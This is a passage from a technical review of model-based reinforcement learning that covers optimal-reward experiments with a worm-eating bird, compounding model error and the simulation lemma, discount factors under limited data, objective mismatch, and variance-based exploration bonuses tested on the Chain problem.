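The inverse-recency reward saves very little computation in this grid, although saving computation is the usual argument for it. After its first meal, the bird can hold only six beliefs about the worm: three in which two corridors are equally likely and three in which the bird is certain where the worm is. Combined with position and hunger, these give fewer than 60 situations to plan for, compared with 15 for a planner that uses only the latest observation. To compute the inverse-recency reward, the bird has to record when each of up to 75 combinations of observation and action last occurred, which is far more than a belief-state planner has to remember. The bird also has to plan again after every step because the reward keeps changing, whereas a belief-state planner with a settled model can work out its policy once and keep it.

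The comparison changes as the grid grows. With 20 corridors, the bird could keep its belief in 20 bits, each recording whether it has checked a particular corridor since its last meal. But those bits can be set in about a million ways, and an exact planner may have to consider the best route for each. A planner with the recency reward would plan over 100 observations and store 500 time values. Adding ordinary finite memory to the model also makes planning harder. *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs* (2025) relies on the equivalence between a policy with finite memory and a memoryless policy on an enlarged state. Each extra bit of memory can therefore double the number of states. A record of the past kept in the reward adds no states to the model, however long it is.

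Sorg and colleagues did not test a larger grid, so it is unknown how much of the 65% would remain on one. They also did not test a bird with the designer's reward and a small amount of memory, a simple alternative that a designer would probably try first.

### Loss that no memory can remove

Even the best bird eats fewer worms when it cannot see them all, 0.115 per step instead of 0.158, a drop of 27%. This drop comes from missing information, so it is not performance loss in the sense defined earlier, and only a better sensor could reverse it. The rest of the planner's shortfall, from 0.115 down to almost nothing, comes from how it handles the observations it receives. A belief state, a small memory or a different reward can all help with this part.

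Experiments do not always separate these two losses. A natural way to measure the effect of partial observability is to compare an agent that sees the full state with one that acts on its latest observation. In the worm grid, the gap between the best agents of each kind is 0.135 worms per step, and memory could close only about two-thirds of it. In other tasks, memory could not close any of the gap. For example, if a prize moves at random between two doors before every attempt, an agent that sees the prize always picks the correct door, while an agent that can't see it picks correctly half the time, however much it remembers.

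*Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025) addresses this problem for current learning agents by collecting tasks in which better memory should raise the score. Its agents are neural networks that learn their own summary of the history, so nobody has to design a belief state or a record of recent actions by hand. The benchmark covers more kinds of hidden information than earlier ones, which tended to test only a few. It compares ways of learning a memory but does not change the agent's reward. The worm grid uses a fixed and forgetful model, so its results cannot show whether a history-dependent reward would still help an agent that can learn what to remember.

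## Loss from inaccurate models

A planner can see everything in its environment, search as far ahead as it needs to, and still choose badly because its model is wrong about what its actions do. Small errors matter because the planner feeds each predicted state back into the model to predict the next one, so a mistake in one prediction becomes the starting point for the next. Suppose a model predicts the next state correctly 99% of the time and never recovers from a mistake. It will predict all of 10 steps correctly about 90% of the time, but all of 100 steps only about 37% of the time.

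### From one step to many

When states are measurements such as positions and speeds, a prediction can be slightly off instead of simply wrong. Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, proved a limit on how far such errors can grow:

$$\text{error after } n \text{ steps} \;\le\; \Delta\,\bigl(1 + K + K^2 + \cdots + K^{n-1}\bigr)$$

Here $\Delta$ is the largest error the model makes in one step, and $K$ is the largest factor by which one step can multiply the distance between two states. After ten steps, the error is at most $10\Delta$ if $K$ is 1, but can reach about $26\Delta$ if $K$ is 1.2. If $K$ is 0.8, the error is less than $4.5\Delta$ after ten steps and never exceeds $5\Delta$, however many steps follow. A marble in a bowl is easier to predict in this sense than a pencil balanced on its point, because the marble ends up at the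 bottom wherever it starts.

Many planners observe the real state and replan after every action, so errors build up only within a single plan. *HaM-World* (2026), which presents a learned model for planning, estimates that such planners rely on the model's accuracy over roughly 3 to 12 steps. When its planner planned further ahead, performance did not always improve, because a longer plan covers more of the future but also compounds more error.

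### The simulation lemma

The simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh (2002) proved in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, is the standard result connecting a model's errors to errors in predicted value. They calculated how many times an agent must try each action in a state before its estimates there are good enough to plan with. The number they derived grows with the fourth power of the number of states, so doubling the states multiplies the required tries by 16.

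Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state the lemma for rewards between 0 and 1:

$$\bigl|V^\pi(s) - \hat V^\pi(s)\bigr| \;\le\; \frac{\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)^2}$$

$V^\pi(s)$ is the true value of following policy $\pi$ from state $s$, and $\hat V^\pi(s)$ is the value the model predicts for the same policy. $\epsilon_R$ is the model's largest error about the expected reward in any state. $\epsilon_T$ is its largest error about where an action leads, measured by summing the absolute differences between the true and predicted probabilities of every next state. If, at worst, the model moves 1% of the probability from the right next states to wrong ones, $\epsilon_T$ is 0.02, because the sum counts that 1% once where it is missing and again where it is extra.

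The proof works like Singh and Yee's proof about approximate values. Let $E$ be the largest gap between true and predicted value in any state. Over one step, the predicted reward is off by at most $\epsilon_R$. The model also puts at most $\epsilon_T/2$ of the probability on wrong next states, and each of these can misstate the future by at most $1/(1-\gamma)$, the full range of possible values. From the next state onwards, the remaining gap is at most $E$. Discounting everything after the first step by $\gamma$ gives

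$$E \;\le\; \epsilon_R + \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)} + \gamma E,$$

which rearranges to the lemma. The squared denominator means that errors about transitions do far more damage over long horizons than errors about rewards, a difference that *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also stresses.

Lobel and Parr point out that this argument overcounts because it adds another $\epsilon_T/2$ of misplaced probability at every step, so the total eventually exceeds 1. They instead track how much the true and predicted distributions overlap. After $t$ steps the overlap is at least $(1-\epsilon_T/2)^t$, which leads to a smaller bound. The table compares the two bounds when the model's rewards are correct.

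| Discount factor | Probability misplaced per step | Largest possible value | Original bound | Lobel and Parr's bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1% | 10 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 0.99 | 1% | 100 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.99 | 10% | 100 | 990 | 90.8 |

Lobel and Parr show with a two-state example that no smaller bound is possible. In reality, the agent stays in a good state forever and earns 1 per step, for a value of 100 when $\gamma = 0.99$. The model wrongly includes a 1% chance at each step of falling into a state with no reward, so it predicts a value of about 50. This error works like extra discounting, because it multiplies expected future reward by another 0.99 at each step.

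An agent in this example loses nothing because it has no choice to make. An error in predicted value causes performance loss only if it changes which policy looks best. The planner may overrate the policy it chooses and underrate the best one, so it can lose up to twice the value error. In the middle row of the table, this allows a loss of 99.5 out of 100.

These bounds use the model's largest error in any state, including states the agent never visits. *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, 2024) gives a version that uses the average error over the states and actions a policy encounters. By this measure, an agent can make its predictions more reliable without improving its model, by staying with states and actions for which the model is accurate.

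If an agent's model is wrong because the agent has seen too little data, more experience would correct it. But some models cannot represent how the environment works, and these stay wrong however much data the agent gets.

### When the model cannot represent the world

Sorg and colleagues tested a model of this kind in two small worlds, called Dark Room and Windy. In both, a bird again eats worms and plans with effectively unlimited depth. It observes its own position, the worm's position and whether it is hungry. Its model is factored, meaning it predicts each of these three variables separately, using only some of the others. This kind of model was compact and accurate in the original three-corridor grid, but its assumptions don't hold in the new worlds. In both worlds, one move in ten also fails and sends the bird in a random direction.

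In Dark Room, worms appear alternately in the two right-hand corners. A dark room of two squares is in the middle of the world, and the bird's position sensor gives the same reading in both squares. The bird's model has one entry for the whole room, so it combines the results of leaving from either square. With the designer's reward, the bird repeatedly enters the room and leaves on the same side, because it expects to come out on the other side sometimes.

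In Windy, the bird can see everything, but a fan in the bottom middle square always blows away from the worm. On that square, 95% of the bird's actions fail and carry it in the wrong direction. The model predicts the bird's next position without using the worm's location, so it represents the wind as random, even though the wind always opposes the bird when it heads for food. With the designer's reward, the bird keeps trying to push past the fan, although walking around it is quicker.

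Sorg and colleagues searched for the best reward of the form

$$R(s,a,s') = \beta_E\,\phi_E(s) + \beta_\delta\,\phi_\delta(s,a,s') + \beta_n\,\phi_n(s,a)$$

As before, $\phi_E$ is 1 when the bird has just eaten and 0 otherwise. The feature $\phi_\delta$ measures how inaccurate the model's recent predictions have been. After each step, the bird compares the predicted probability of each outcome with what happened, counting 1 for the outcome that occurred and 0 for the others. It keeps a running average of these differences, giving the newest a weight of 0.1. It then squares the averages for the outcome in question and takes their mean over the three variables.

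Averaging before squaring lets the feature distinguish a wrong model from a noisy world. If the model gives an outcome a probability of 0.5 and the outcome occurs half the time, the differences of $+0.5$ and $-0.5$ mostly cancel, and the squared average is about 0.013. If the outcome occurs every time while the prediction stays at 0.5, the differences never cancel, and the squared average approaches 0.25. Both worlds included random movements to test whether the feature could make this distinction.

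A penalty on model error creates a problem at the start, when the bird's model is bad everywhere. The last feature, $\phi_n$, deals with this by rewarding the bird for actions it has seldom tried. It is the mean of $1/(n+1)$ over the three variables, where $n$ counts past tries in the circumstances relevant to each variable. It starts at 1 and shrinks as the bird gains experience.

The table gives the average number of worms per step over 200 trials of 200,000 steps each.

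| Agent's reward | $\beta_E$ | $\beta_\delta$ | $\beta_n$ | Dark Room | Windy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random actions) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0044 | 0.0018 |
| Designer's reward | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.0138 | 0.0335 |
| Best found for Dark Room | 0.267 | −0.963 | 0.047 | 0.0895 | 0.0782 |
| Best found for Windy | 0.219 | −0.975 | 0.048 | 0.0896 | 0.0806 |
| Rounded coefficients | 0.25 | −1 | 0.05 | 0.0896 | 0.0801 |
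| Best agent that walks round | – | – | – | 0.0903 | 0.0826 |

In Dark Room, the bird ate a worm about every 72 steps with the designer's reward and about every 11 with the best reward. The best reward makes the bird take the long way round, and it closes 99% of the gap to the best agent that avoids the room. A belief-state agent could do better by using the room as a short cut, but the comparison leaves it out, so the share of the full performance loss that the reward recovers is unknown. In Windy, where the paper describes walking round as optimal, the best reward recovers 96% of the loss.

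Each tuned reward also worked in the other world. In Windy, the reward tuned for Dark Room scored only 3% less than the reward tuned for Windy. In Dark Room, the difference between the two was about the size of the measurement error. This transfer makes sense because the rewards do not refer to specific locations. The courier's charge worked only because the designer knew which passage was the problem, whereas this bird finds the bad places from its own failed predictions. Although the obstacles differ, the bird does better in both worlds by staying away from places its model handles badly.

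That remedy suits worlds with a good detour around the places where the model is inaccurate. With the rounded reward, a lasting error of 0.5 in the bird's predicted position reduces its reward by $0.25/3$, or about 0.083, per step. Three such steps cancel the 0.25 the bird gets for a meal, so if the only route to food crossed a longer stretch of this kind, the penalty could keep the bird from going to eat. Sorg and colleagues did not compare the new reward with a better model. In Windy, letting the position prediction depend on the worm's position would remove the false assumption, and it would take little extra computation because the worm has only two possible positions.

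### When the agent has too little data

An agent can plan badly even with the right kind of model if it built the model from only a few observations. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, showed that such an agent may do better if it discounts the future more heavily than the designer does. They therefore separate the discount factor used to judge the agent, $\gamma_D$, from the one the agent plans with, $\gamma$. Using a lower discount factor for planning also gives the agent a different goal. In the 2010 framework of Sorg and colleagues, the designer may change both the agent's rewards and how it adds them up over time.

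A smaller $\gamma$ can help because it reduces overfitting. When a model is built from few observations, chance makes some policies look better than they are. The more policies a planner has to choose from, the more likely it is to choose one of these.

Theorem 1 shows that $\gamma$ controls the number of candidates. Fix the states, the actions and the reward function, and count every policy that would be optimal under at least one possible set of transition probabilities. The theorem makes three claims about this set:

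- At $\gamma = 0$ it contains exactly one policy, provided that every state has a single action with the highest immediate reward.
- Raising $\gamma$ never removes a policy from it.
- For some $\gamma$ below 1 it contains at least $|A|^{|S|-2}$ of the $|A|^{|S|}$ possible policies, where $|A|$ and $|S|$ are the numbers of actions and states. This requires that some states offer a higher maximum reward than others.

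With 10 states and 2 actions, the number of candidates rises from 1 to at least 256 out of 1,024.

The proof that raising $\gamma$ removes no policies uses a slowed-down world. Suppose a policy is optimal in some world at $\gamma = 0.5$. In a second world, every action leaves the agent where it is with probability 8/9 and otherwise works as before. At $\gamma = 0.9$, every policy in the second world is worth exactly five times what it was worth in the original at $\gamma = 0.5$, so the same policy is still optimal. For the claim about large $\gamma$, Jiang and colleagues pick almost any policy and construct a world in which it is optimal. Each action the policy recommends leads permanently to the most rewarding state, and every other action leads permanently to a worse one. When $\gamma$ is large enough, this difference outweighs any immediate reward.

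Theorem 2 turns the count into a limit on performance loss. It assumes that the agent knows the rewards, which lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, and has tried every action $n$ times in every state. With probability at least $1-\eta$,

$$\text{loss} \;\le\; \underbrace{\frac{\gamma_D-\gamma}{(1-\gamma_D)(1-\gamma)}\,R_{\max}}_{\text{shorter horizon}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\log\frac{2\,|S|\,|A|\,|\Pi_{R,\gamma}|}{\eta}}}_{\text{estimated model}}$$

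where $|\Pi_{R,\gamma}|$ is the number of candidate policies from Theorem 1. The shorter-horizon term is the most reward the agent can overlook by discounting too heavily, and it vanishes when $\gamma$ reaches $\gamma_D$. The estimated-model term grows with $\gamma$, because a longer horizon compounds more error and admits more candidates, and it shrinks as the agent collects data. The trade-off suggests that an agent should plan over a longer horizon as its data increase.

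The bound shows this direction but gives little information about the size of the loss. With $\gamma_D = 0.99$, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $R_{\max} = 1$, the shorter-horizon term alone is 90, and an agent could lose at most 100. With 10 states, 2 actions, 20 tries of each action in each state and $\eta = 0.05$, the estimated-model term is about 117, counting all 1,024 policies as candidates. Reducing that term to 10 would take about 2,700 tries of each action in each state.

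Another theorem in the paper applies even when the agent does not know the rewards. It replaces the count of policies with a measure of how well the policies' values could fit pure noise. Jiang and colleagues did not prove that this measure always rises with $\gamma$, but it rose steadily in their averages over 10,000 random environments.

They then tested the prediction on 1,000 randomly generated MDPs with 10 states and 2 actions. Each action led to 5 of the 10 states with random probabilities, average rewards were random numbers between 0 and 1, and $\gamma_D$ was 0.99. For each MDP they generated 1,000 data sets of each of four sizes: 5, 10, 20 and 50 sequences of ten random actions. The smallest data sets averaged only 2.5 observations per state-action pair.

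A related comparison fixed the number of observations per pair and scored each policy in both the estimated model and the true environment. As $\gamma$ rose, the policies scored steadily better in the model, but their loss in the true environment fell at first and then rose again, as it does when a statistical model becomes too flexible for its data. The best $\gamma$ rose with the amount of data. In the main experiment, its average stayed between 0.4 and 0.65, far below the 0.99 used to judge the agents. The best $\gamma$ also rose with the data in nearly every individual MDP, so the pattern was not just a product of averaging.

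Short planning horizons do little harm in random MDPs. Every action can lead to half of the states, and rewards are spread throughout, so an agent seldom has to give up much now to reach something valuable later. In the earlier example, where an agent must walk eight unrewarded steps to a permanent reward, heavy discounting would make the agent miss nearly all of the available reward, even if it limited the harm from a poor model.

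Limited computation can have the same effect as limited data. Jiang and colleagues also tested UCT, a method that plans by simulating many possible futures from the current state, on a standard benchmark in which a robot looks for valuable rocks. UCT had an accurate simulator, but a finite number of simulated futures gives only a rough estimate of what will happen. With 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 simulations, UCT scored best at an intermediate planning depth, which increased with the number of simulations. By contrast, looking further could only help the depth-limited planner on the worm grid, because it examined every possibility at each step.

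A designer does not know the best $\gamma$ in advance, but can estimate it by cross-validation, which means building a model from part of the data and testing policies in a model built from the rest. In the random MDPs, cross-validation did nearly as well as the best fixed $\gamma$ at every data size, while no single fixed value did well at all of them. The test can overrate short-sighted policies, because a model built from a small validation set contains less randomness than the real environment.

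Lefebvre and Durand complain that bounds like Theorem 2 are loose because they ignore the structure of the environment. They divide the loss into a bias, which comes from heavier discounting even with a perfect model, and a variance, which comes from planning with an estimated one. They already had a bound on the bias from the work on shallow planning. Their new bound on the variance is

$$\hat\epsilon\,\frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma_B} \;+\; \kappa\,\frac{\gamma_B-\gamma}{1-\gamma_B}\cdot\frac{\hat\delta/2}{1-\gamma_B(1-\hat\delta/2)}$$

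Here $\gamma_B$ is a discount factor large enough that increasing it would not change the best policy, and $\hat\epsilon$ is the loss from the estimated model, measured with the agent's own $\gamma$. As in the earlier bound, $\kappa$ is the largest difference in value between two states. The quantity $\hat\delta$ measures how differently actions affect the next state, but only where the estimated model leads the agent to a different choice. It falls to zero once the agent has enough data to choose correctly everywhere.

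This helps in environments where actions have little influence or all states are about equally good, since both the bias and the variance are then small. The new bound is tighter than the one in Theorem 2 when the estimated model is fairly good or $\gamma$ is close to 1, but it can be looser otherwise. Most of the random MDPs Lefebvre and Durand sampled fell in the range where it is tighter. Computing the bound requires knowledge of the true environment, so a designer can use it to guide their judgement but not to choose a value of $\gamma$.

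Lefebvre and Durand also connect short horizons with partial observability. An agent that cannot tell which state it is in gains little from planning its next moves carefully. They took 10,000 random MDPs with 10 states each and merged the states into fewer and fewer observations. The discount factor the agent needed tended to fall as the number of observations fell, and with a single observation $\gamma = 0$ was enough. They then trained agents to balance a pole on a moving cart. With perfect sensors, the largest $\gamma$ they tried, 0.98, gave the best results. With moderately noisy sensors, some smaller values did better, and with very noisy sensors no value helped.

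### Adjusting depth to the model's accuracy

A single discount factor shortens every plan by the same amount, even where the model is reliable. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, proposed an early method that adjusts the horizon from state to state. Their agent is a Q-learner that uses a model to look up to $H$ steps ahead when it updates its values. It also learns how much model error to expect over the next $h$ steps from each state:

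$$\hat{\mathcal E}(s,h) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\,W(s_0) + \gamma W(s_1) + \cdots + \gamma^{h-1} W(s_{h-1}) \;\big|\; s_0 = s\,\bigr]$$

$W$ is the model's one-step error in a state. The expected error has the same form as a return, so the agent can learn it with ordinary reinforcement learning by treating $W$ as the reward. The agent then averages the predictions from every horizon between 0 and $H$, weighting each in proportion to $\exp(-\hat{\mathcal E}(s,h)/\tau)$, where $\tau$ sets how quickly the weight falls as the expected error grows.

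Xiao and colleagues tested this in a maze of four rooms with a model that was perfect in three of them and predicted random positions in the fourth. The agent learned to look ahead in the first three rooms and to rely on its own experience in the fourth. It learned considerably faster than an agent without a model. An agent that always looked five steps ahead failed to learn.

This approach and the penalty in Dark Room both depend on a record of where the model fails, but they use it differently. The bird avoids those places, while the agent in the maze can still go there but stops trusting the model's predictions. The maze agent's approach is safer when the goal might lie in the bad area, because it doesn't change the designer's reward, but the agent needs another way to learn what to do there. The approach also worked less well when the agent had to learn its model during the task. The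 basic method gave no improvement in that case, and Xiao and colleagues got good results only after training the model on the half of the data with the smallest expected errors.

The best planning depth can be shorter than the horizon over which a model is reliable. *Certified World Models* (2026) calculated how many steps ahead a learned model of a swinging two-link arm stayed predictable. The horizon was 82 steps for one version of the model and 156 for another, but the planner scored best at half those depths, 41 and 78 steps. Planning to the full calculated horizon did slightly worse than planning to the best depth found by trial and error.

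### Why the most accurate model may not plan best

Even when errors compound, the model with the smallest one-step error may not be the best one for planning. *Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Talvitie, 2017) demonstrated this with a simple shooting game. The player moves a spaceship along the bottom of the screen and fires at three targets, each with a bullseye that moves from side to side. The model predicts each pixel of the next image from the current one. A single image does not show which way a bullseye is moving, so the model cannot predict the bullseyes, although it can predict everything else perfectly.

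This should be a minor fault, because the player earns points for hitting any part of a target. Yet the model with the lowest possible one-step error was useless. After one step it produced an image with misplaced bullseyes, unlike any image in its training data. Its predictions from that image were worse, and within a few steps whole targets had vanished. Another model of the same kind made the same one-step errors on real images but gave sensible predictions even from a faulty image. Talvitie obtained such models by training them to predict the real next image from their own earlier predictions. When the bullseyes moved, this method made planning possible, while the usual training failed. The usual training did better when the bullseyes were fixed, because the model could then represent them perfectly.

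Jiang traces the problem to how designers measure one-step error. The simulation lemma requires the model to give the right probabilities to the right states. When it does, errors grow no faster than in many methods without a model. But designers often train a model to predict a state close to the real one, for example pixel by pixel, and a predicted image can be close by this measure while showing an impossible situation.

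Training a model to predict only rewards can also go wrong, even though rewards are all a planner adds up. Jiang gives an example in which the agent's first move leads to state A or state C with equal probability. Going left earns 1 in A and 0 in C, and going right earns 0 in A and 1 in C. A false model predicts that the agent always reaches a state B, where both actions earn 0.5. Suppose the designer tests both models on random actions by comparing predicted with actual rewards. The false model is always off by 0.5, so its average squared error is 0.25. The true model predicts A or C at random, so its predicted reward is off by 1 half the time and its average squared error is 0.5. The false model therefore scores better, although an agent that used it would have no reason to choose left in A or right in C.

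The planner adds another difficulty because it picks the plan with the highest estimated value. If ten plans are all worth 5 and the model's estimates are each off by up to 1 in either direction, the planner picks the plan whose value the model overestimates most. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) argues that planners generally seek out regions where a model is over-optimistic, so better average accuracy need not prevent serious failures. *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection* (2026) found that, on a simulated spacecraft landing task, prediction error could keep falling during training while the planner's score rose and then collapsed.

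Researchers call this gap between prediction and performance "objective mismatch". *Gibbs Variational Last Layers for Long-Horizon Dynamics Learning* (2026) reviews methods that try to close it by making the model most accurate where its errors would change the agent's decisions. In another 2010 paper, Sorg, Lewis and Singh suggested a more direct approach: adjusting the model's parameters to improve the agent's performance instead of the accuracy of the model's predictions.

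Two recent studies show that poor performance can also come from what the planner tries to maximise. Joyjeet Singh (not the Satinder Singh who worked on optimal rewards) tested three versions of a learned model in a simulated world of two rooms joined by a door (*The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, 2026). The largest one-step error among the versions was seven times the smallest. For goals 25 steps away, the more accurate versions succeeded more often. For goals 100 steps away, the least accurate version succeeded in 80% of trials, the most accurate in 26% and the remaining one in 14%.

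Singh (2026), in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, then traced the reason to how the planner scored plans. It used the distance between the predicted final state and the goal, measured in the model's internal representation. This distance rose with real distance up to about 80 units, then levelled off, and shrank slightly beyond 120. When the goal was far away, a plan that moved further from it could therefore score better. The most accurate version of the model predicted well enough for its task. Even 75 steps ahead, its error was only 19% of the error from assuming that nothing had moved.

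Singh left this version of the model unchanged and gave the planner a new score, a learned estimate of the number of steps between two states. Success on distant goals rose from 26% to 98%. With a simpler score, the straight-line distance between positions read from the model's representation, it rose to 88%. The learned score did better because it accounted for the wall between the rooms. Its estimates were 24% higher for two points on opposite sides of the wall than for two points in the same room separated by the same straight-line distance.

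The best score depended on the model. With the version that had succeeded in 14% of trials, the learned score raised success to only 34%, while the straight-line score raised it to 70%. Singh attributes this to the version's larger errors, which produced predicted states unlike real ones, where the learned score was unreliable and the straight-line score worked better. The results come from one small environment and a single training run of each version, but they agree with the experiments on the worm-eating bird in showing that the best goal to give a planner depends on the mistakes its model makes.

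## Loss from limited learning and exploration

An agent can end up with a perfect policy and still collect far less reward than it could have, because it took too long to learn. The Bayes-optimal learner would keep this loss as small as possible, but it requires too much computation to run.

### Planning what to find out

The Bayes-optimal learner begins with a prior, its initial probabilities for the environments it might face. Experience turns this prior into a belief $b$ about how the environment works. When the learner plans, it predicts how each outcome would change its belief:

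$$Q^*(\langle s,b\rangle,a) = R(b,s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid b,s,a)\,\max_{a'} Q^*(\langle s',b'\rangle,a')$$

Here $R$ and $T$ are the reward and transition probabilities averaged over the belief $b$, and $b'$ is the agent's belief after it updates on the outcome.

*BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) gives the example of a caterpillar that hatches on a weed, where each bite has a reward of 21. Walking to a nearby bush has a reward of −5. The bush has better food with probability 0.1 and is otherwise empty. Suppose the better food has a reward of 40 a bite and walking back also has a reward of −5. The caterpillar can stay on the weed forever, or it can explore by trying one bite of the bush and returning if it is empty. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$, staying is worth 2,100 and exploring about 2,220, so exploring is better. Staying is better with $\gamma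 = 0.9$, where it is worth 210 and exploring only about 165.

So the Bayes-optimal caterpillar explores in the first case and stays put in the second. According to *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023), a Bayes-optimal learner takes an exploratory action only if this raises its expected return over the time it has. It may therefore never find the best policy, and the designer should not want it to if the search would sacrifice too much return.

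Planning is hard for the learner because it has to account for every combination of state and belief. In a world with five states and two actions, each step can turn out in ten ways, so ten steps of planning cover ten billion sequences of events. *Learning is planning* (2012) states that even choosing an action within a fixed margin of the ideal at every step is intractable, although in many situations an agent can do so efficiently on all but a polynomial number of steps. In *Planning to the Information Horizon of BAMDPs via Epistemic State Abstraction*, Arumugam and Singh (2022) suggest measuring the difficulty of such a problem by how hard it is, in the worst case, to gather the information that would end the agent's uncertainty.

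### A bonus for uncertainty

One approximation that takes little computation is to update the belief after every step but plan as if it would never change again. The agent then plans in a single average model, which has no more states than the environment. This planner assigns no value to information. In the caterpillar's average model, a bite of the bush is worth 4, so the caterpillar never leaves the weed, whatever its discount factor.

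Sorg proposed to make up for this by changing the agent's reward. His method, which also appeared separately as *Variance-Based Rewards for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2012), adds this bonus to the average reward:

$$\hat R(b,s,a) = \beta_R\,\sigma_R(b,s,a) + \beta_T \sqrt{\sum_{s'} \sigma_T^2(s' \mid b,s,a)}$$

The quantity $\sigma_R$ is the standard deviation of the agent's belief about the expected reward, and $\sigma_T^2$ is the variance of its belief about the probability of reaching $s'$. The designer chooses the weights $\beta_R$ and $\beta_T$. Both terms measure the agent's ignorance, not randomness in the world. An agent that has tossed a coin 10,000 times cannot predict the next toss, but it knows the probability of heads almost exactly, so its bonus for tossing again is close to zero.

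For the caterpillar, the standard deviation of a bite of the bush is $40\sqrt{0.1 \times 0.9} = 12$. With $\beta_R = 1.5$, a bite seems to be worth $4 + 18 = 22$. When $\gamma = 0.99$, this is just enough to make the caterpillar leave the weed. After one bite, it knows what the bush contains, so the bonus disappears and the caterpillar decides whether to stay or go back based on the food alone. When $\gamma = 0.9$, the caterpillar correctly stays on the weed despite the same bonus. With $\beta_R = 2$, it would go to the bush in both cases, so too large a bonus can make an agent explore when it shouldn't.

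### What the theorem guarantees

Sorg derived suitable weights from Chebyshev's inequality. It implies that a random quantity with standard deviation $\sigma$ differs from its mean by $\sigma/\sqrt{\rho}$ or more with probability at most $\rho$. If $\rho$ is small, $\sigma/\sqrt\rho$ is therefore a safe limit on the error of the average model. Sorg pays the agent this limit as a bonus. For rewards between 0 and 1 and an environment with $S$ states, the weights are

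$$\beta_R = \frac{1}{\sqrt\rho}, \qquad \beta_T = \frac{\gamma S}{\sqrt\rho\,(1-\gamma)}$$

The weight on transitions is larger because, as in the simulation lemma, errors about transitions do more damage than errors about rewards.

With these weights, the agent very probably doesn't underestimate the value of any state. This optimism makes exploration efficient. The agent takes the action that looks best, and either the action is about as good as it looks or the agent gathers experience that lowers the estimate. It cannot keep ignoring a good action just because its estimate of that action is too low.

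Let $C(s,a)$ be the number of times the agent has to try action $a$ in state $s$ before the bonus there stays below $\epsilon(1-\gamma)^2/4$ with high probability. Sorg's theorem states that, with probability at least $1-4\delta$, the agent's policy is within $4\epsilon$ of optimal on all but

$$O\!\left(\frac{\sum_{s,a} C(s,a)}{\epsilon(1-\gamma)^2}\,\ln\frac{1}{\delta}\,\ln\frac{1}{\epsilon(1-\gamma)}\right)$$

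steps. The theorem assumes that the real environment was drawn from the agent's prior. It also assumes that experience with one action never increases the number of tries another action needs.

The prior makes an enormous difference to $C$. An agent that knows its world is deterministic needs to try each action only once in each state. At the other extreme, an agent knows the rewards but learns the transition probabilities from counts, separately for each state and action. Its bonus shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ after $n$ tries. For this agent, with 5 states, 2 actions, $\gamma = 0.99$, $\epsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, Sorg's formula requires about $1.6 \times 10^{18}$ tries of each action in each state, and a weight $\beta_T$ of about 31,000. The theorem shows that the learning time grows only polynomially, but it is no use for forecasting how long an agent will take. Sorg notes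 that the best weights in practice tend to be much smaller than the prescribed ones.

Later work tightened the guarantee considerably. Ma and Lee (2025), in *EUBRL*, replace the added bonus with a weighted average of estimated reward and uncertainty. The less the agent knows about an action, the less its reward estimate counts. Their agent is within $\epsilon$ of optimal on all but roughly

$$\frac{SA}{\epsilon^2(1-\gamma)^3} + \frac{S^2A}{\epsilon(1-\gamma)^2}$$

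steps, where $A$ is the number of actions and the formula leaves out constants and logarithms. In the same small world this comes to about $10^7$ steps, against about $10^{23}$ for Sorg's bound, and for small $\epsilon$ no method can do much better. Ma and Lee also show how the approach can fail. In a choice between two slot machines, an agent whose prior is confident and wrong has so little uncertainty that it may keep playing the worse machine forever. Sorg's theorem rules this case out by assuming that the prior is correct.

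### The chain and the Wumpus

Sorg first tested the variance bonus on a standard problem called Chain. Five states form a line. One action moves the agent a step along the line, or gives a reward of 10 if the agent is already at the end. The other action returns the agent to the start and gives a reward of 2. With probability 0.2, the agent gets the result of the action it didn't choose. (Sorg's text gives the rewards as 1 and 0.2, but his totals fit 10 and 2.) An agent that always tries to go forward earns 3,677 per 1,000 steps on average, while one that always tries to go back earns about 1,603. A learner that settles for the small, immediate reward loses more than half of what it could earn.

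The table gives average totals over the first 1,000 steps. BEETLE approximates full Bayesian planning by compressing the set of beliefs. BOSS draws several models from the belief and plans as if the agent could choose the most favourable one in each state. The remaining agents plan in the average model. Here $n$ is the number of times the agent has tried a given action in a given state.

| Agent | Learns each state and action separately | Knows each action has one slip probability | Knows all slips have the same probability |
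|---|---|---|---|
| BEETLE | 1,754 | 3,648 | 3,650 |
| BOSS | 3,003 | 3,651 | 3,657 |
| Average model, no bonus | 3,078 | 3,257 | 3,642 |
| Bonus proportional to $1/n$ | 3,430 | 3,642 | 3,645 |
| Bonus proportional to $1/\sqrt n$ | 3,462 | 3,642 | 3,645 |
| Variance bonus | 3,465 | 3,637 | 3,645 |

When the agent knew little in advance, planning in the average model scored 599 points less than planning with full knowledge of the environment, and the variance bonus recovered 387 of those points. Even a Bayes-optimal learner could not recover all 599, because it also has to learn the environment. The differences between the three bonuses were within the error, with standard errors between 20 and 50 points. Ma and Lee's newer method scored 3,473 on the same problem, which is also within the error of the bonuses' scores. Sorg tuned the weight of each bonus separately for each entry in the table,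 so the comparison with BEETLE and BOSS somewhat favours the bonuses.

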